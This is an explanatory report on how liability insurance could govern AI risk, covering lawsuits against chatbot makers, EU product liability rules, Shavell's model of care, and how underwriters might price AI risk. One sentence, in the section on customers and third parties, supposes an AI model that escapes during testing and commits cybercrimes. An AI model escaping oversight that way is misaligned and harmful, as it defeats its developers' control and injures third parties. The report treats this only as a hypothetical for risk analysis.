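# Insurance as private governance of AI risk

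## How insurance, legal liability and AI risk are connected

In an insurance contract, an insurer agrees to pay for a possible future loss in return for a fixed sum, the premium. Liability insurance covers what a company must pay to others it has harmed. Since insurers lose money when their customers cause harm, they have a reason to find out how careful those customers are. They can charge careless customers more, attach conditions to the cover, or refuse it. "Regulation by insurance" is the thesis that insurers can reduce harm by influencing how their customers behave. In the 2020s, legal scholars and policy researchers began to ask whether this could work for artificial intelligence, which changes faster than legislatures pass laws.

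### From a harm to an insurer

In 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a California state court. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that the chatbot gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). Suppose a court accepts a claim like this and the developer has liability insurance. The figures below are invented.

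The policy has a limit of $10 million, the most the insurer will pay, and a retention of $1 million, the part of the loss that the developer pays itself. If the court awards $4 million, the developer pays $1 million and the insurer pays $3 million. If the court awards $25 million, the developer pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $10 million, and the developer owes the remaining $14 million. The victim bears any part of that the developer cannot pay. The insurer usually pays for the defence lawyers too, so the case costs it money even if the developer wins.

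Policies often carry one limit for each claim and another for the whole policy period. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) gives the example of a technology company with a per-claim limit of $5 million whose customers file 50 separate lawsuits after a data breach. All 50 come from one event, so the insurer owes at most $5 million in total. Cristian Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but he finished this research before joining.

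Before selling the policy, the insurer underwrites the risk, which means assessing the developer and deciding whether to offer cover, at what price and on what terms. For a chatbot that people consult about their health, an underwriter would want to know how many people do so, how the developer tests the answers and what complaints have come in. If the underwriter expects one such developer in fifty to lose a $4 million case in a given year, the expected payout is $3 million divided by 50, or $60,000 per policy. The premium has to cover that plus expenses and a margin. The insurer then passes part of its risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, so that one very bad year does not ruin it.

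Moral hazard and adverse selection, two old problems in insurance, also apply to AI. Moral hazard means that insured parties have less reason to take care because someone else pays for the loss. A developer with a generous policy, for example, may skip a round of safety tests. Adverse selection means that the riskiest customers tend to be the most eager to buy insurance when insurers cannot tell them apart from safer ones. An insurer that charges everyone an average premium then attracts riskier-than-average customers, and if it raises the premium, it drives away the careful ones.

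Both problems get worse the less an insurer knows about how its customers use AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, focuses on this lack of information. It describes underwriters who cannot check which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether its claimed safeguards exist. Fathom, which promotes licensed private verifiers of AI systems, sponsored the report, and this finding supports the case for such verifiers. But the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, heard much the same from 144 market participants in 2025. Their answers rested mostly on opinion because insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI.

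### Which policy pays for which loss

Few companies hold a policy with "AI" in its title. They hold ordinary business policies, most of which predate generative AI, and whether an AI loss falls under one of them depends on the wording. Cover for AI losses under a policy that neither mentions nor prices them is silent AI cover. Affirmative AI cover names the losses and states the terms on which the insurer pays. Four types of policy matter most:

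- **Commercial general liability** covers injury to other people and damage to their property. Trout expects that it might pay when an AI agent built into a physical product hurts someone.
- **Technology errors and omissions** covers losses that a faulty technology product or service causes to others. Wrong information, a bug in generated code or a financial transaction in breach of contract would be typical AI claims. Some of these policies include intellectual property.
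- **Cyber** insurance covers data breaches and attacks on computer systems. A developer whose agent opened a security hole in a customer's network might be able to claim under it, though Trout thinks this unusual.
- **Directors' and officers'** insurance covers claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it, for instance by shareholders who say that executives misled them about AI risks.

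The pastor's case fits none of these neatly. His injury is bodily, which suggests general liability, but it came from bad information rather than a physical product, which suggests errors and omissions. If the developer had a different insurer for each, both could argue that the other should pay. Trout notes that courts tend to resolve ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour, and he reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to pay for most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far. That could change quickly, because many insurers are now seeking exclusions, wording that removes AI losses from cover.

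The losses and claims vary widely in size. CSIS lists CAD 812 for Air Canada, whose chatbot misled a customer; $25 million for the engineering firm Arup, after criminals used AI-generated likenesses of its executives; $110 million demanded from Google in a defamation claim over its AI search summaries; and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the AI developer Anthropic. Two of these cases do not fit the report's explanation that all four resulted from a system confidently generating false content. In the Arup fraud, the AI worked as the criminals intended, and Anthropic's dispute was over copyright, not false answers.

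Who pays depends on these differences. Arup lost its own money and owed nobody damages, so liability insurance would not have covered the loss. Companies need a separate crime policy for that, and CSIS says most do not carry one. The insurers' list of AI losses also includes privacy breaches and discrimination by hiring software, and some employers have employment practices cover for discrimination. A growing number of lawsuits against chatbot makers concern physical injury and psychological harm, including suicide.

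### Why liability comes first

A liability insurer pays only when its customer owes someone money. If the law does not hold a developer liable for a harm, the insurer has no reason to ask about that harm, charge for it or demand precautions against it, and the developer has no reason to buy cover for it. Liability insurance can therefore regulate only the harms for which developers can be held liable.

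Even where liability exists, insurers benefit from reducing payouts, whether or not that reduces harm. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, concedes that insurers sometimes get a better return from lawyers than from safety measures. Because Trout works in AI insurance, this concession carries more weight than his optimism. If victims must prove carelessness, companies benefit from leaving no evidence of it. Trout proposes making developers liable for certain catastrophes regardless of fault, so that preventing accidents becomes the surest way to reduce payouts.

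Liability also needs a defendant who can pay. A company with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause is judgment-proof, and it has too little reason to prevent that harm. Character.AI, a chatbot company once valued at a billion dollars, faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company was bankrupt in October 2026. It also had serious trouble with revenue, so the lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy. Whatever the cause, insurance bought beforehand can give people with unpaid claims a second source of money. It also gives an insurer with real capital at risk a reason to ask about safety while the company is still operating.

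### The present state of AI liability law

The United States has no general AI liability statute, so ordinary tort law, the mostly state-level law of civil wrongs, applies. Under negligence, a claimant has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under product liability, the claimant argues that the product was defective. Both kinds of argument appear in current cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, filed three suits in San Francisco in October that accuse OpenAI of negligence, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a lawsuit in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

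Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots. This federal provision protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on a single day in October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five more by private plaintiffs at about the same time. These are mostly accusations so far, so an insurer setting a premium today knows that claims are coming but not how often they will succeed.

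The European Union planned more deliberately, but part of its plan has failed. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, and nothing has replaced it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens demanded that liability rules return, while the centre-right held that the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, is enough.

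What remains is the revised Product Liability Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so from 9 December, and its definition of a product includes software. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Liability does not depend on fault: the injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Several provisions matter for AI in particular:

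- In judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to go on learning after release.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption.
- A manufacturer that still controls its software cannot escape by arguing that the defect arose later through an update, or through the lack of a necessary safety update.
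- No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes to the injured person. This is a real difference from developers' contracts with business customers, which commonly cap what the developer pays.

Under the Directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. These categories include an injury like the pastor's, but not Google's alleged defamation, Anthropic's copyright dispute or bias in a hiring tool, which other laws may cover.

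A directive also needs national legislation before people can rely on it against a private company, and not all member states are ready. The German parliament was due to vote on its bill on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release that week confirmed that the bill had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a blog for small businesses.

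### Forcing functions and their targets

A forcing function makes a company change its conduct by making the alternative unavailable or more expensive. CSIS gives the example of oil shipping, where nearly all major terminals turn away tankers that lack insurance for spills, collisions and injuries. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude. Most of the world's tankers stopped carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

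Insurance can more easily put pressure on deployers, which use AI models in their products or work, than on the developers that build those models. Business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove that they are insured, and a small software vendor cannot ignore that. Developers face some of the same pressure. Trout calls general liability and cyber policies practically a prerequisite for selling to large companies. But a developer can meet that requirement with a standard policy whose underwriter never looked at its model, and the richest developers can pay many losses themselves.

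Insurers' own behaviour can change too. An insurer that has been providing silent AI cover without charging for it must eventually study the risk, price it or exclude it, and a court ruling, a reinsurer's new terms or a statute can force that choice. Because the party affected can vary, evidence that insurance changes the behaviour of a hospital using a diagnostic tool does not show that it changes the behaviour of the company that trained the underlying model.

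### An early proposal

Anat Lior's *Insuring AI* (2022), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, set out an early version of the case for insurance as AI governance. Most writing on AI and insurance had dealt with how AI would affect the insurance business. Lior argued that insurers could use prices, deductibles, coverage limits and safety conditions to influence how AI companies behave, while also making sure that victims get paid.

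She argued that regulators and insurers should adapt their existing policies to AI, as the United Kingdom did when it extended motor insurance to self-driving cars in 2018, because they lacked the knowledge and time to design a special AI policy. The companies that make or distribute AI should be the main buyers of cover, at least at first, because they can do the most to prevent harm. She pointed to cyber insurance as a warning, because the users of software bought the policies but had little control over how safe the software was. In her view, insurance should be compulsory for particularly dangerous but essential activities, or where the market would otherwise fail, but not for products such as robot vacuum cleaners. She took no position on which liability regime AI should have, but said that strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, would best secure insurers' influence.

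Lior answered the objection that insurers have too little data by arguing that most AI systems take over a specific task from a human, so past losses from humans doing that task give a starting point. She expected premiums to start high and fall as insurers gained experience. This argument was fair for self-driving cars, but it is much weaker for the general-purpose models of 2026, which do thousands of tasks, sometimes for thousands of companies at once, and have no single human equivalent whose loss record insurers could use. Lior did see part of this difficulty, warning that AI systems built on common technology could fail together, and she expected governments to step in above some level of loss. She also thought that AI able to match people across many domains was probably decades away, and accepted that existing insurance would not be enough for it.

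On moral hazard, she replied that insurers earn more when their customers have fewer accidents, and will therefore keep carelessness in check. That gives insurers a motive to reward care, but they can do little of that unless they can also tell careful AI companies from careless ones.

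## When being insured makes a company more careful, and when less

Much of the economic literature on insurance is about moral hazard, in which being insured makes people less careful. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurance can also make them more careful, because insurers save on claims and compete for customers. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its competitors.

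### The insurer's tools

Ben-Shahar and Logue listed eleven tools, and illustrated many of them in a shorter version of the article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Insurers use seven of the tools before any loss occurs:

- They charge careful customers less. Car insurers often gave a 20 percent discount to owners who installed LoJack, a transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars.
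- They leave part of each loss with the customer, through deductibles and copayments.
- They refuse to insure some customers at all.
- They coach customers. Pollution insurers send engineers to landfills to examine how the owners built them and how they dispose of waste.
- They enforce private safety codes, which are often stricter than the law.
- They pay for safety research. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the ratings.
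- They lobby for stricter laws, as car insurers did for airbags.

The other four tools apply after a loss. When insurers investigate claims, they turn vague legal standards into simple rules, such as the presumption that the driver behind is at fault in a rear-end collision. Customers must limit the damage or lose their cover, and insurers refuse to pay for excluded losses. If insurers find that a customer lied on the application, they can cancel the policy, which is much cheaper than verifying every application in advance.

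Most of these tools require information. Ben-Shahar and Logue concede that customers know better than insurers which precautions they have taken, but argue that insurers often know better what those precautions are worth, because they see claims from many customers. Insurers need years of claims to gain this advantage, and AI insurers do not have that history.

### Doubts about the tools

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that the thesis of regulation by insurance is too optimistic. In their view, most of what insurers do about carelessness only offsets the carelessness that insurance itself causes. A driver with a deductible, for example, has more reason to be careful than a driver whose policy pays for everything, but no more reason than a driver without insurance. Showing that insurance reduces harm therefore requires comparing insured companies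 with uninsured ones, rather than with companies that have poorly designed policies.

They also argued that after an insurer pays to reduce a customer's risk, a rival can poach that customer. Suppose an insurer spends $3 million on engineers whose advice lowers a customer's expected losses by $1 million a year for ten years. The advice is worth far more than it costs. But business policies usually run for a year. At the first renewal, a rival that didn't pay for engineers can offer the customer a premium that reflects the lower risk. The first insurer has to match that offer or lose the customer, so it recovers only about $1 million of its $3 million. An insurer that expects this may not send the engineers.

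This is a serious objection to the tools that insurers pay for themselves, such as coaching and research. It matters less for risk-based pricing, because the customer pays for the precaution and can get the lower premium from any insurer that recognises it. Large insurers can also share the cost of research, as the car insurers do, but Trout calls such cooperation the exception. He also cites other failures that sceptics have documented: insurers have charged too little to gain market share, and some have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information instead of preventing accidents.

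*The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers as a group have a long-term interest in preserving risk, because they need it to stay in business, even though each insurer gains in the short term when its own customers become safer. The car insurers' record is some evidence against this, because crash ratings and airbags made driving safer for everyone, including their competitors' customers.

### A model of care

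Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when insurance makes a careless party more careful. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, began with a judgment-proof party that has no insurance. Let *x* be the amount a firm spends on care each year, *p(x)* the chance that it causes an accident that year, *L* the harm from the accident, and *A* the firm's assets. Spending more on care lowers *p(x)*. The cost to society is *x + p(x)·L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so even if the law holds it liable for all the harm, it will choose *x* to minimise

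*x + p(x)·min(L, A)*,

where *min(L, A)* is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. If the assets are smaller, the firm ignores the part of the harm that it could never pay for, and spends too little on care.

Now suppose that the firm has a policy that pays for all the harm above a retention *R*. It then minimises

*x + premium + p(x)·R*.

Care can save this firm money only by lowering its premium, if the insurer observes *x* and charges accordingly, or by lowering its expected spending on the retention. If the premium is the same for everyone and the retention is small, care saves the firm almost nothing.

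How much insurance changes a firm's care depends on the policy, as some invented figures show. A firm with $500 million in assets runs a system that could cause $5 billion of harm. It could cut the yearly chance of that harm from 2% to 1% by spending $10 million a year on care. Full cover here means a policy that pays the entire $5 billion, with no retention.

| Whose cost | Yearly cost without care | Yearly cost with care | Is care worth it? |
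|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100m | $60m | Yes |
| Firm without insurance | $10m | $15m | No |
| Firm with full cover, premium depends on care | $100m | $60m | Yes |
| Firm with full cover, flat premium | $100m | $110m | No |
| Firm with a $300m limit, premium depends on care | $16m | $18m | No |

Society should want the firm to take care, because $10 million of spending prevents $50 million of expected harm. Without insurance, the firm will not spend the money, because it can lose at most $500 million and care lowers its expected loss by only 1% of that, or $5 million. With full cover and a premium that depends on care, the firm pays $100 million if it is careless and $50 million if it is careful, so it spends the $10 million. If the insurer cannot observe care, it has to assume the firm is careless and charge $100 million either way, so the firm has no reason to spend anything on care.

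The policy with a $300 million limit fails for a different reason. The insurer charges the firm $3 million if it takes care and $6 million if it doesn't. But the harm exceeds the limit by $4.7 billion, so an accident still wipes out the firm's own $500 million. Care reduces the expected loss from this from $10 million to $5 million. In total, care saves the firm $8 million, which is less than the $10 million it costs.

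*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) derives the general rule behind this result. If the premium depends on care, a firm that cannot cover the whole harm behaves as though its assets plus its insurance coverage were at stake. In the example, spending $10 million to cut the risk by one percentage point is worthwhile only if more than $1 billion is at stake. The firm has $500 million in assets, so its policy limit must exceed $500 million.

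A large retention would not make this firm careful, because a retention can do that only if the company can afford to pay it. With a flat premium, the retention would have to exceed $1 billion to make care worthwhile, and the firm has only $500 million.

The firm also has little reason to buy the policy that would make it careful. It expects to lose $10 million a year without insurance, while it pays $60 million with the best policy in the table. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm, so 70% of the premium for full cover would go towards losses that this person could never have paid. Someone who strongly dislikes risk may still buy insurance, but only if their assets are above a certain level. This weak incentive to buy insurance is the main theoretical argument for making it compulsory.

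Insurance can only make a rich firm less careful or leave its level of care unchanged. If the firm in the example had $6 billion, it would have to pay for the whole harm itself, so it would spend the $10 million even without insurance. Full cover would preserve that incentive if the premium depended on the firm's care, but would destroy it if the premium were flat.

Flat-priced insurance can weaken a poorer firm's incentives too. Shavell describes an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may spend less on training. Without the policy, it would at least have its own $200 million to lose. In general, Shavell expects insurers to be better at rewarding good equipment, which they can inspect, than careful behaviour, which they usually cannot observe.

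Even when cover is too small to prevent bankruptcy, paying the premium can make the policyholder less careful, because it leaves them with less to lose. In Shavell's example, a person with $200,000 faces a possible $1 million liability and buys $500,000 of cover for $30,000. An accident would take everything this person owns with or without the policy, but after paying the premium they own only $170,000.

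A flat premium does improve one decision, which is whether to engage in the risky activity at all. Suppose the system in the example earns the firm $40 million a year. An uninsured firm will run it because the firm expects to lose only $10 million, even though the system costs society at least $60 million. If the firm had to pay $100 million for full cover, it would shut the system down. Trout relies on this effect when he argues that crude pricing can still be useful. An insurer that knows a company's size, its sector and how widely it deploys its AI can charge more for more activity, even if it knows nothing about the company's precautions.

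The example simplifies several things:

- Premiums equal expected payouts. Real insurers add their expenses and profit, which makes voluntary purchase even less attractive.
- The premium does not reduce the firm's assets. If it did, the limit would have to be about $515 million rather than $500 million.
- Money spent on care does not reduce the firm's assets either. If it did, care would become slightly cheaper, because the firm would be spending money that it might otherwise lose to victims. With a 1% chance of an accident, this is worth only $100,000.
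- The owners lose nothing but the firm's present assets. In reality, bankruptcy also costs them future profits.

Expected future profits can give owners a strong reason to take care. If the owners in the example expected future profits worth another $600 million, they would have $1.1 billion at stake and would take care without insurance. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout discusses, found that this motive can make firms more careful than is best for society when lawsuits are the main threat to their survival. When poor profits are the main threat, firms spend less on safety to stay in business, and take even less care than the simple model predicts. Evans and Gilpatric doubted that insurance would help such firms. Trout disagrees, because insurers can also set conditions and refuse cover, but he expects them to ensure a minimum level of safety, not the ideal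 one.

### Which failures insurers can correct

Trout's framework generalises the comparison between the poor firm and the rich one. He defines a net regulatory effect as an improvement in care over what liability law, the market and companies' self-interest would produce without insurance. Insurers' efforts therefore count only to the extent that they more than offset the moral hazard their policies create. If companies already took the right amount of care, there would be nothing to gain, so Trout looks for distortions, which are circumstances that push companies away from that amount, and asks whether insurers are able and willing to correct them.

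In Shavell's model, the distortion comes from being judgment-proof, but overconfidence can also distort a firm's decisions. People often treat a very small probability as zero, and managers who expect to stay for a few years have little reason to prepare for a disaster that may come in thirty. Suppose care would halve the yearly risk, and the rich firm's managers believe that risk is 0.2% when it is really 2%. They would expect $10 million of care to save only $5 million, so they would not buy it. An insurer that knows the true risk would offer to cut their premium by $50 million if they took that care.

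For this to work, the insurer has to judge the risk better than the managers do, and the managers have to buy a policy that looks ten times too expensive to them. Trout thinks insurers often do judge it better, partly because regulators force them to think about rare events. European insurers must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving a year's losses, so they should fail no more than once in 200 years. But he acknowledges that underwriters also face short-term pressures and may sell underpriced policies now and leave the losses to their successors.

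Safety research tends to get too little money because it is expensive at the outset and competitors can copy the results. An insurer that covers several competitors benefits whichever of them uses the research. Similarly, LoJack, a car-tracking device, deters thieves from stealing other people's cars too. Individual owners therefore buy too few of the devices, while an insurer with many customers in the same city gains from the wider effect. But rival insurers can copy research as easily as rival manufacturers can, so insurers have most reason to pay for it when one of them, or a group acting together, covers most of an industry.

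Companies may also take too little care because they expect the government to rescue them or compensate their victims. Insurance can help if private companies have to pay before the government does. Trout points to the American programmes for nuclear accidents and terrorism, in which the government promised to cover some very large losses and private companies took on more of the risk below that level. But he also reports evidence that the terrorism programme made insurers less careful, so if the government prices its promise poorly, the insurer can end up taking too little care instead of the company.

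Insurers can do less to make companies careful when those companies are racing for market share. If a company gains more by releasing a product early than by making it safer, a fair premium only charges it for the liability costs it already faced. Insurers would have to insist on minimum safety standards, which they can do more easily than the competing companies because they do not care which customer wins.

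### Customers and third parties

Trout expects insurers to improve safety more where companies harm third parties than where they harm their own customers. Customers can refuse to buy a dangerous product, or pay less for it, so the manufacturer has a reason to make it safer even without liability. People who live near a chemical plant have no such influence over its owner. Trout's AI examples are a customer who follows a model's bad advice and, for third parties, the victims of a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes.

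Shavell similarly found that requiring a firm to carry insurance tends to do more harm than good if the victims are customers who understand the danger. That condition matters for AI because few people can judge how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Where customers cannot see how safe a product is, Trout thinks insurers could act as inspectors, because they lose money if they certify something unsafe.

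Combining these arguments, Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential to make companies more careful about rare catastrophes that harm third parties. Customers don't press companies to prevent these catastrophes, companies tend to underestimate the risk, and the damage can exceed a company's assets. But these are also the cases where insurers have the fewest past losses to show them how much a precaution reduces the risk. The careful firm in the worked example gets its lower premium only because the insurer knows that spending $10 million on precautions halves the risk.

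### Reducing harm and reducing liability

So far, we have assumed that the firm pays for all the harm it causes, up to the value of its assets and insurance. In practice, victims have to win their cases, so lawyers can save an insurer more than safety measures do, as Trout concedes. Suppose that victims of the firm with full cover must prove carelessness, and succeed 80% of the time. The insurer then expects to pay $80 million a year. Spending $10 million on care would halve this, saving $40 million. Suppose that spending the same amount on lawyers, and on keeping damaging findings out of the written record, would reduce the victims' success rate to 30%. That would save $50 million without making accidents any less likely.

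Secrecy can increase harm if engineers never learn what went wrong. Trout reports that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked. He recommends disclosure rules, which make it harder for companies to hide evidence.

Strict liability narrows the gap, since it leaves lawyers less to dispute. If victims succeed 95% of the time, and good lawyers can reduce that only to 90%, the lawyers save the insurer $5 million, while care saves it $47.5 million. Some gap remains because companies can still dispute whether their system caused the harm, and some victims never sue.

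Ben-Shahar and Logue offer another argument for strict liability, based on which insurer pays. If manufacturers are not liable for dangerous products, the victims' health, disability and life insurers pay instead. Those insurers rarely know which products their customers use, so they cannot charge more to customers who use dangerous ones. According to the Cato Institute version, a manufacturer's liability insurer collects detailed information about design, quality control and sales, and can use it to set the premium.

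Shavell's model complicates the case for strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so care removes all of its expected liability instead of half. In the example, an uninsured firm would take care under negligence if it had more than $500 million in assets, but under strict liability only if it had more than $1 billion. A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, ranked the two rules the other way when care requires money rather than effort, so the theory does not settle which rule works better for uninsured firms.

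The advantage of a negligence rule also depends on courts recognising proper care, which will be difficult for AI systems because their developers do not yet agree on what proper care is. Shavell found that if courts judged care perfectly, firms would not buy liability insurance, because taking care would be a cheaper way to avoid paying damages. Under strict liability, even a careful firm can owe damages, so its insurer still has a reason to look for ways to prevent accidents.

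## How insurers price AI risk

An underwriter builds a premium from an estimate of the claims a customer will make, plus several additions:

*premium = F × S + E + K + U*

*F* is the expected number of claims in a year, and *S* is the average amount the insurer pays on each. *E* is the insurer's expenses. *K* is the cost of the capital it must hold to cover claims in a bad year. *U* is a margin in case the other estimates are wrong.

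The chatbot developer in the first section had a one-in-fifty chance of a claim that would cost its insurer $3 million, so *F × S* is $60,000. Suppose the insurer also spends $20,000 on selling and running the policy, and holds $400,000 of capital against it, on which its investors want 10% a year. The premium comes to $120,000 before any margin for uncertainty. (All the figures in this section's worked examples are invented.)

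For AI, *U* is the difficult part. An insurer with 100 such customers expects two claims a year, costing $6 million in total. It will see no claims in some years and four or five in others, but this variation evens out as the insurer sells more policies. If the insurer has underestimated *F*, however, and the true chance is one in ten, it should expect ten claims and $30 million of payouts every year, and each extra policy adds to the loss. An underwriter who is unsure of *F* will therefore charge more than the best estimate suggests, offer a lower limit, or decline to insure.

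A discount for safety needs still more knowledge, because the insurer has to work out how far a particular precaution lowers *F* or *S*.

### Nine tests of insurability

Insurers often judge a new kind of risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance and reinsurance companies.

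| Criterion | What insurers want | Problem with generative AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance, at a predictable rate | Without systematic validation, nobody can tell whether failures are random | Short of violation |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can survive | Faulty code could disrupt services on a massive scale | Violation |
| Average loss | Moderate claims | Misinformation and regulatory fines can be very expensive | Violation |
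| Loss frequency | Enough similar claims to estimate a rate | Data are scarce and uses differ widely | Short of violation |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little that the insurer does not | Insurers struggle to check the risks and how customers manage them | Violation |
| Premiums | A price that covers costs and that customers can afford | Charges for uncertainty may be too high for small firms | Short of violation |
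| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | Short of violation |
| Public policy | Cover that fits social values | Some outputs are harmful or biased | Short of violation |
| Legality | Cover that complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing | Short of violation |

Jia and colleagues single out these three violations in their summary. CSIS relies on their assessment, but in one passage it replaces average loss with loss frequency. Jia and colleagues, however, expect enough claims to estimate frequency in the medium term. They also call their verdicts subjective and rate older AI systems that classify or forecast as relatively insurable.

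Two of the violations look less serious for a single policy than in the table. An insurer can cap what it pays on each policy, so an enormous maximum loss threatens it mainly when many customers claim at once. An underwriter also would not average Air Canada's misled customer with Anthropic's copyright settlement, because they are different kinds of claim that insurers can price separately or exclude. This weakens CSIS's argument that AI has no stable average loss because known losses vary so widely. Information asymmetry is harder to fix, and it affects every policy.

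In February 2025, Jia and colleagues also surveyed 600 people with influence over their organisation's insurance, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. All worked at organisations that used generative AI. More than 90% wanted cover for its risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication, reported from the survey's charts that about half would add 10–20% to their organisation's insurance costs and more than 15% would add over 20%. Among the smallest firms, fewer than 40% would pay at least 10% more.

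These are answers to a hypothetical question, and the researchers call the willingness to pay surprisingly high. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms believed their current policies covered generative AI, so it is unclear how many would really pay extra.

Demand was strongest among heavy users of AI and firms that had already suffered severe AI failures. Jia and colleagues interpret this as a sign of adverse selection, but they may overstate the problem, because an insurer can ask about both AI use and past failures and set premiums accordingly. The quality of a customer's safeguards is much harder to check.

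### How little underwriters ask

The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed underwriters about AI losses because it had no claims data to analyse. The survey covered 65 loss scenarios, but only four received enough responses to report, and none of those received more than 19. The Association scored each scenario out of five for both plausibility and size, then multiplied the two scores. Wrong advice to a professional firm's clients scored highest at 10.7 out of 25, followed by system downtime at 9.8, injury in a self-driving car at 8.2 and a product recall at 4.6.

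The underwriters were not very worried, but the basis for their confidence is unclear. In the professional advice scenario, 89% thought customers managed the risk adequately, while a third did not know whether those customers tested their AI adequately. At least some underwriters therefore approved of customers' risk management without knowing whether it included adequate testing. Insurers cannot charge law firms less for checking their chatbots' citations if they do not ask whether the firms do so.

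### Prices from past claims

Insurers traditionally value a precaution by comparing the claims of customers who take it with the claims of those who don't. This takes a lot of data when losses are rare. Suppose a safeguard halves a developer's yearly chance of a claim, from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an insurer would need about 2,300 company-years of claims data with the safeguard and as many without it.

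Insurers could eventually collect enough claims data from deployers to price their risk, because there are many of them, but far too few companies train the largest models for insurers to do the same there. In both cases, the models would keep changing while the claims came in.

Insurers can't easily assess a company's AI risk from the outside. Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, in a contribution to the report by Jia and colleagues, notes that insurers can often assess cyber risk from public data, but most AI systems are internal to individual companies, so insurers have little to study.

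CSIS cites 362 AI incidents that the Stanford AI Index tracked in 2025, up 55% from 2024, and an estimate of about 800 consumer lawsuits over AI against American businesses in the same year. Calculating a frequency from either number also requires a measure of AI use. For example, if AI use doubled while incidents rose by 55%, incidents per use would have fallen by more than a fifth.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) presents a ratio of incidents to usage for frontier AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company produced the paper with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper also discusses the biases in its incident index. Bias is a problem because the news reports failures of famous products but not, for example, a wrong figure in a small firm's accounts.

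CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, to run an incident database modelled on the one for aviation safety. CSIS considers this the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one on which the other three depend. The database would help insurers estimate *F* and *S*. To justify a discount, insurers would also need it to record which safeguards each company had in place, and they would need the same information about similar companies that had no incident.

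### Prices from tests and scenarios

An insurer without past claims can instead break a claim into the steps that lead to it and estimate each one. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a year with the developer's chatbot about their health:

- In one conversation in 100,000, the chatbot gives dangerous advice. That makes 100 cases a year.
- One in 50 of these people comes to serious harm, which makes two.
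- One in 100 injured people wins a claim, which makes 0.02 claims a year, the same one-in-fifty chance as before.

An insurer can get the number of conversations from the developer's logs and estimate the rate of dangerous advice by testing the model. The other two rates depend on medicine and on courts, so testing the model won't reveal them. Errors in the three rates also multiply, so if each rate could be three times too high or too low, the expected payout could be anywhere between about $2,200 and $1.6 million.

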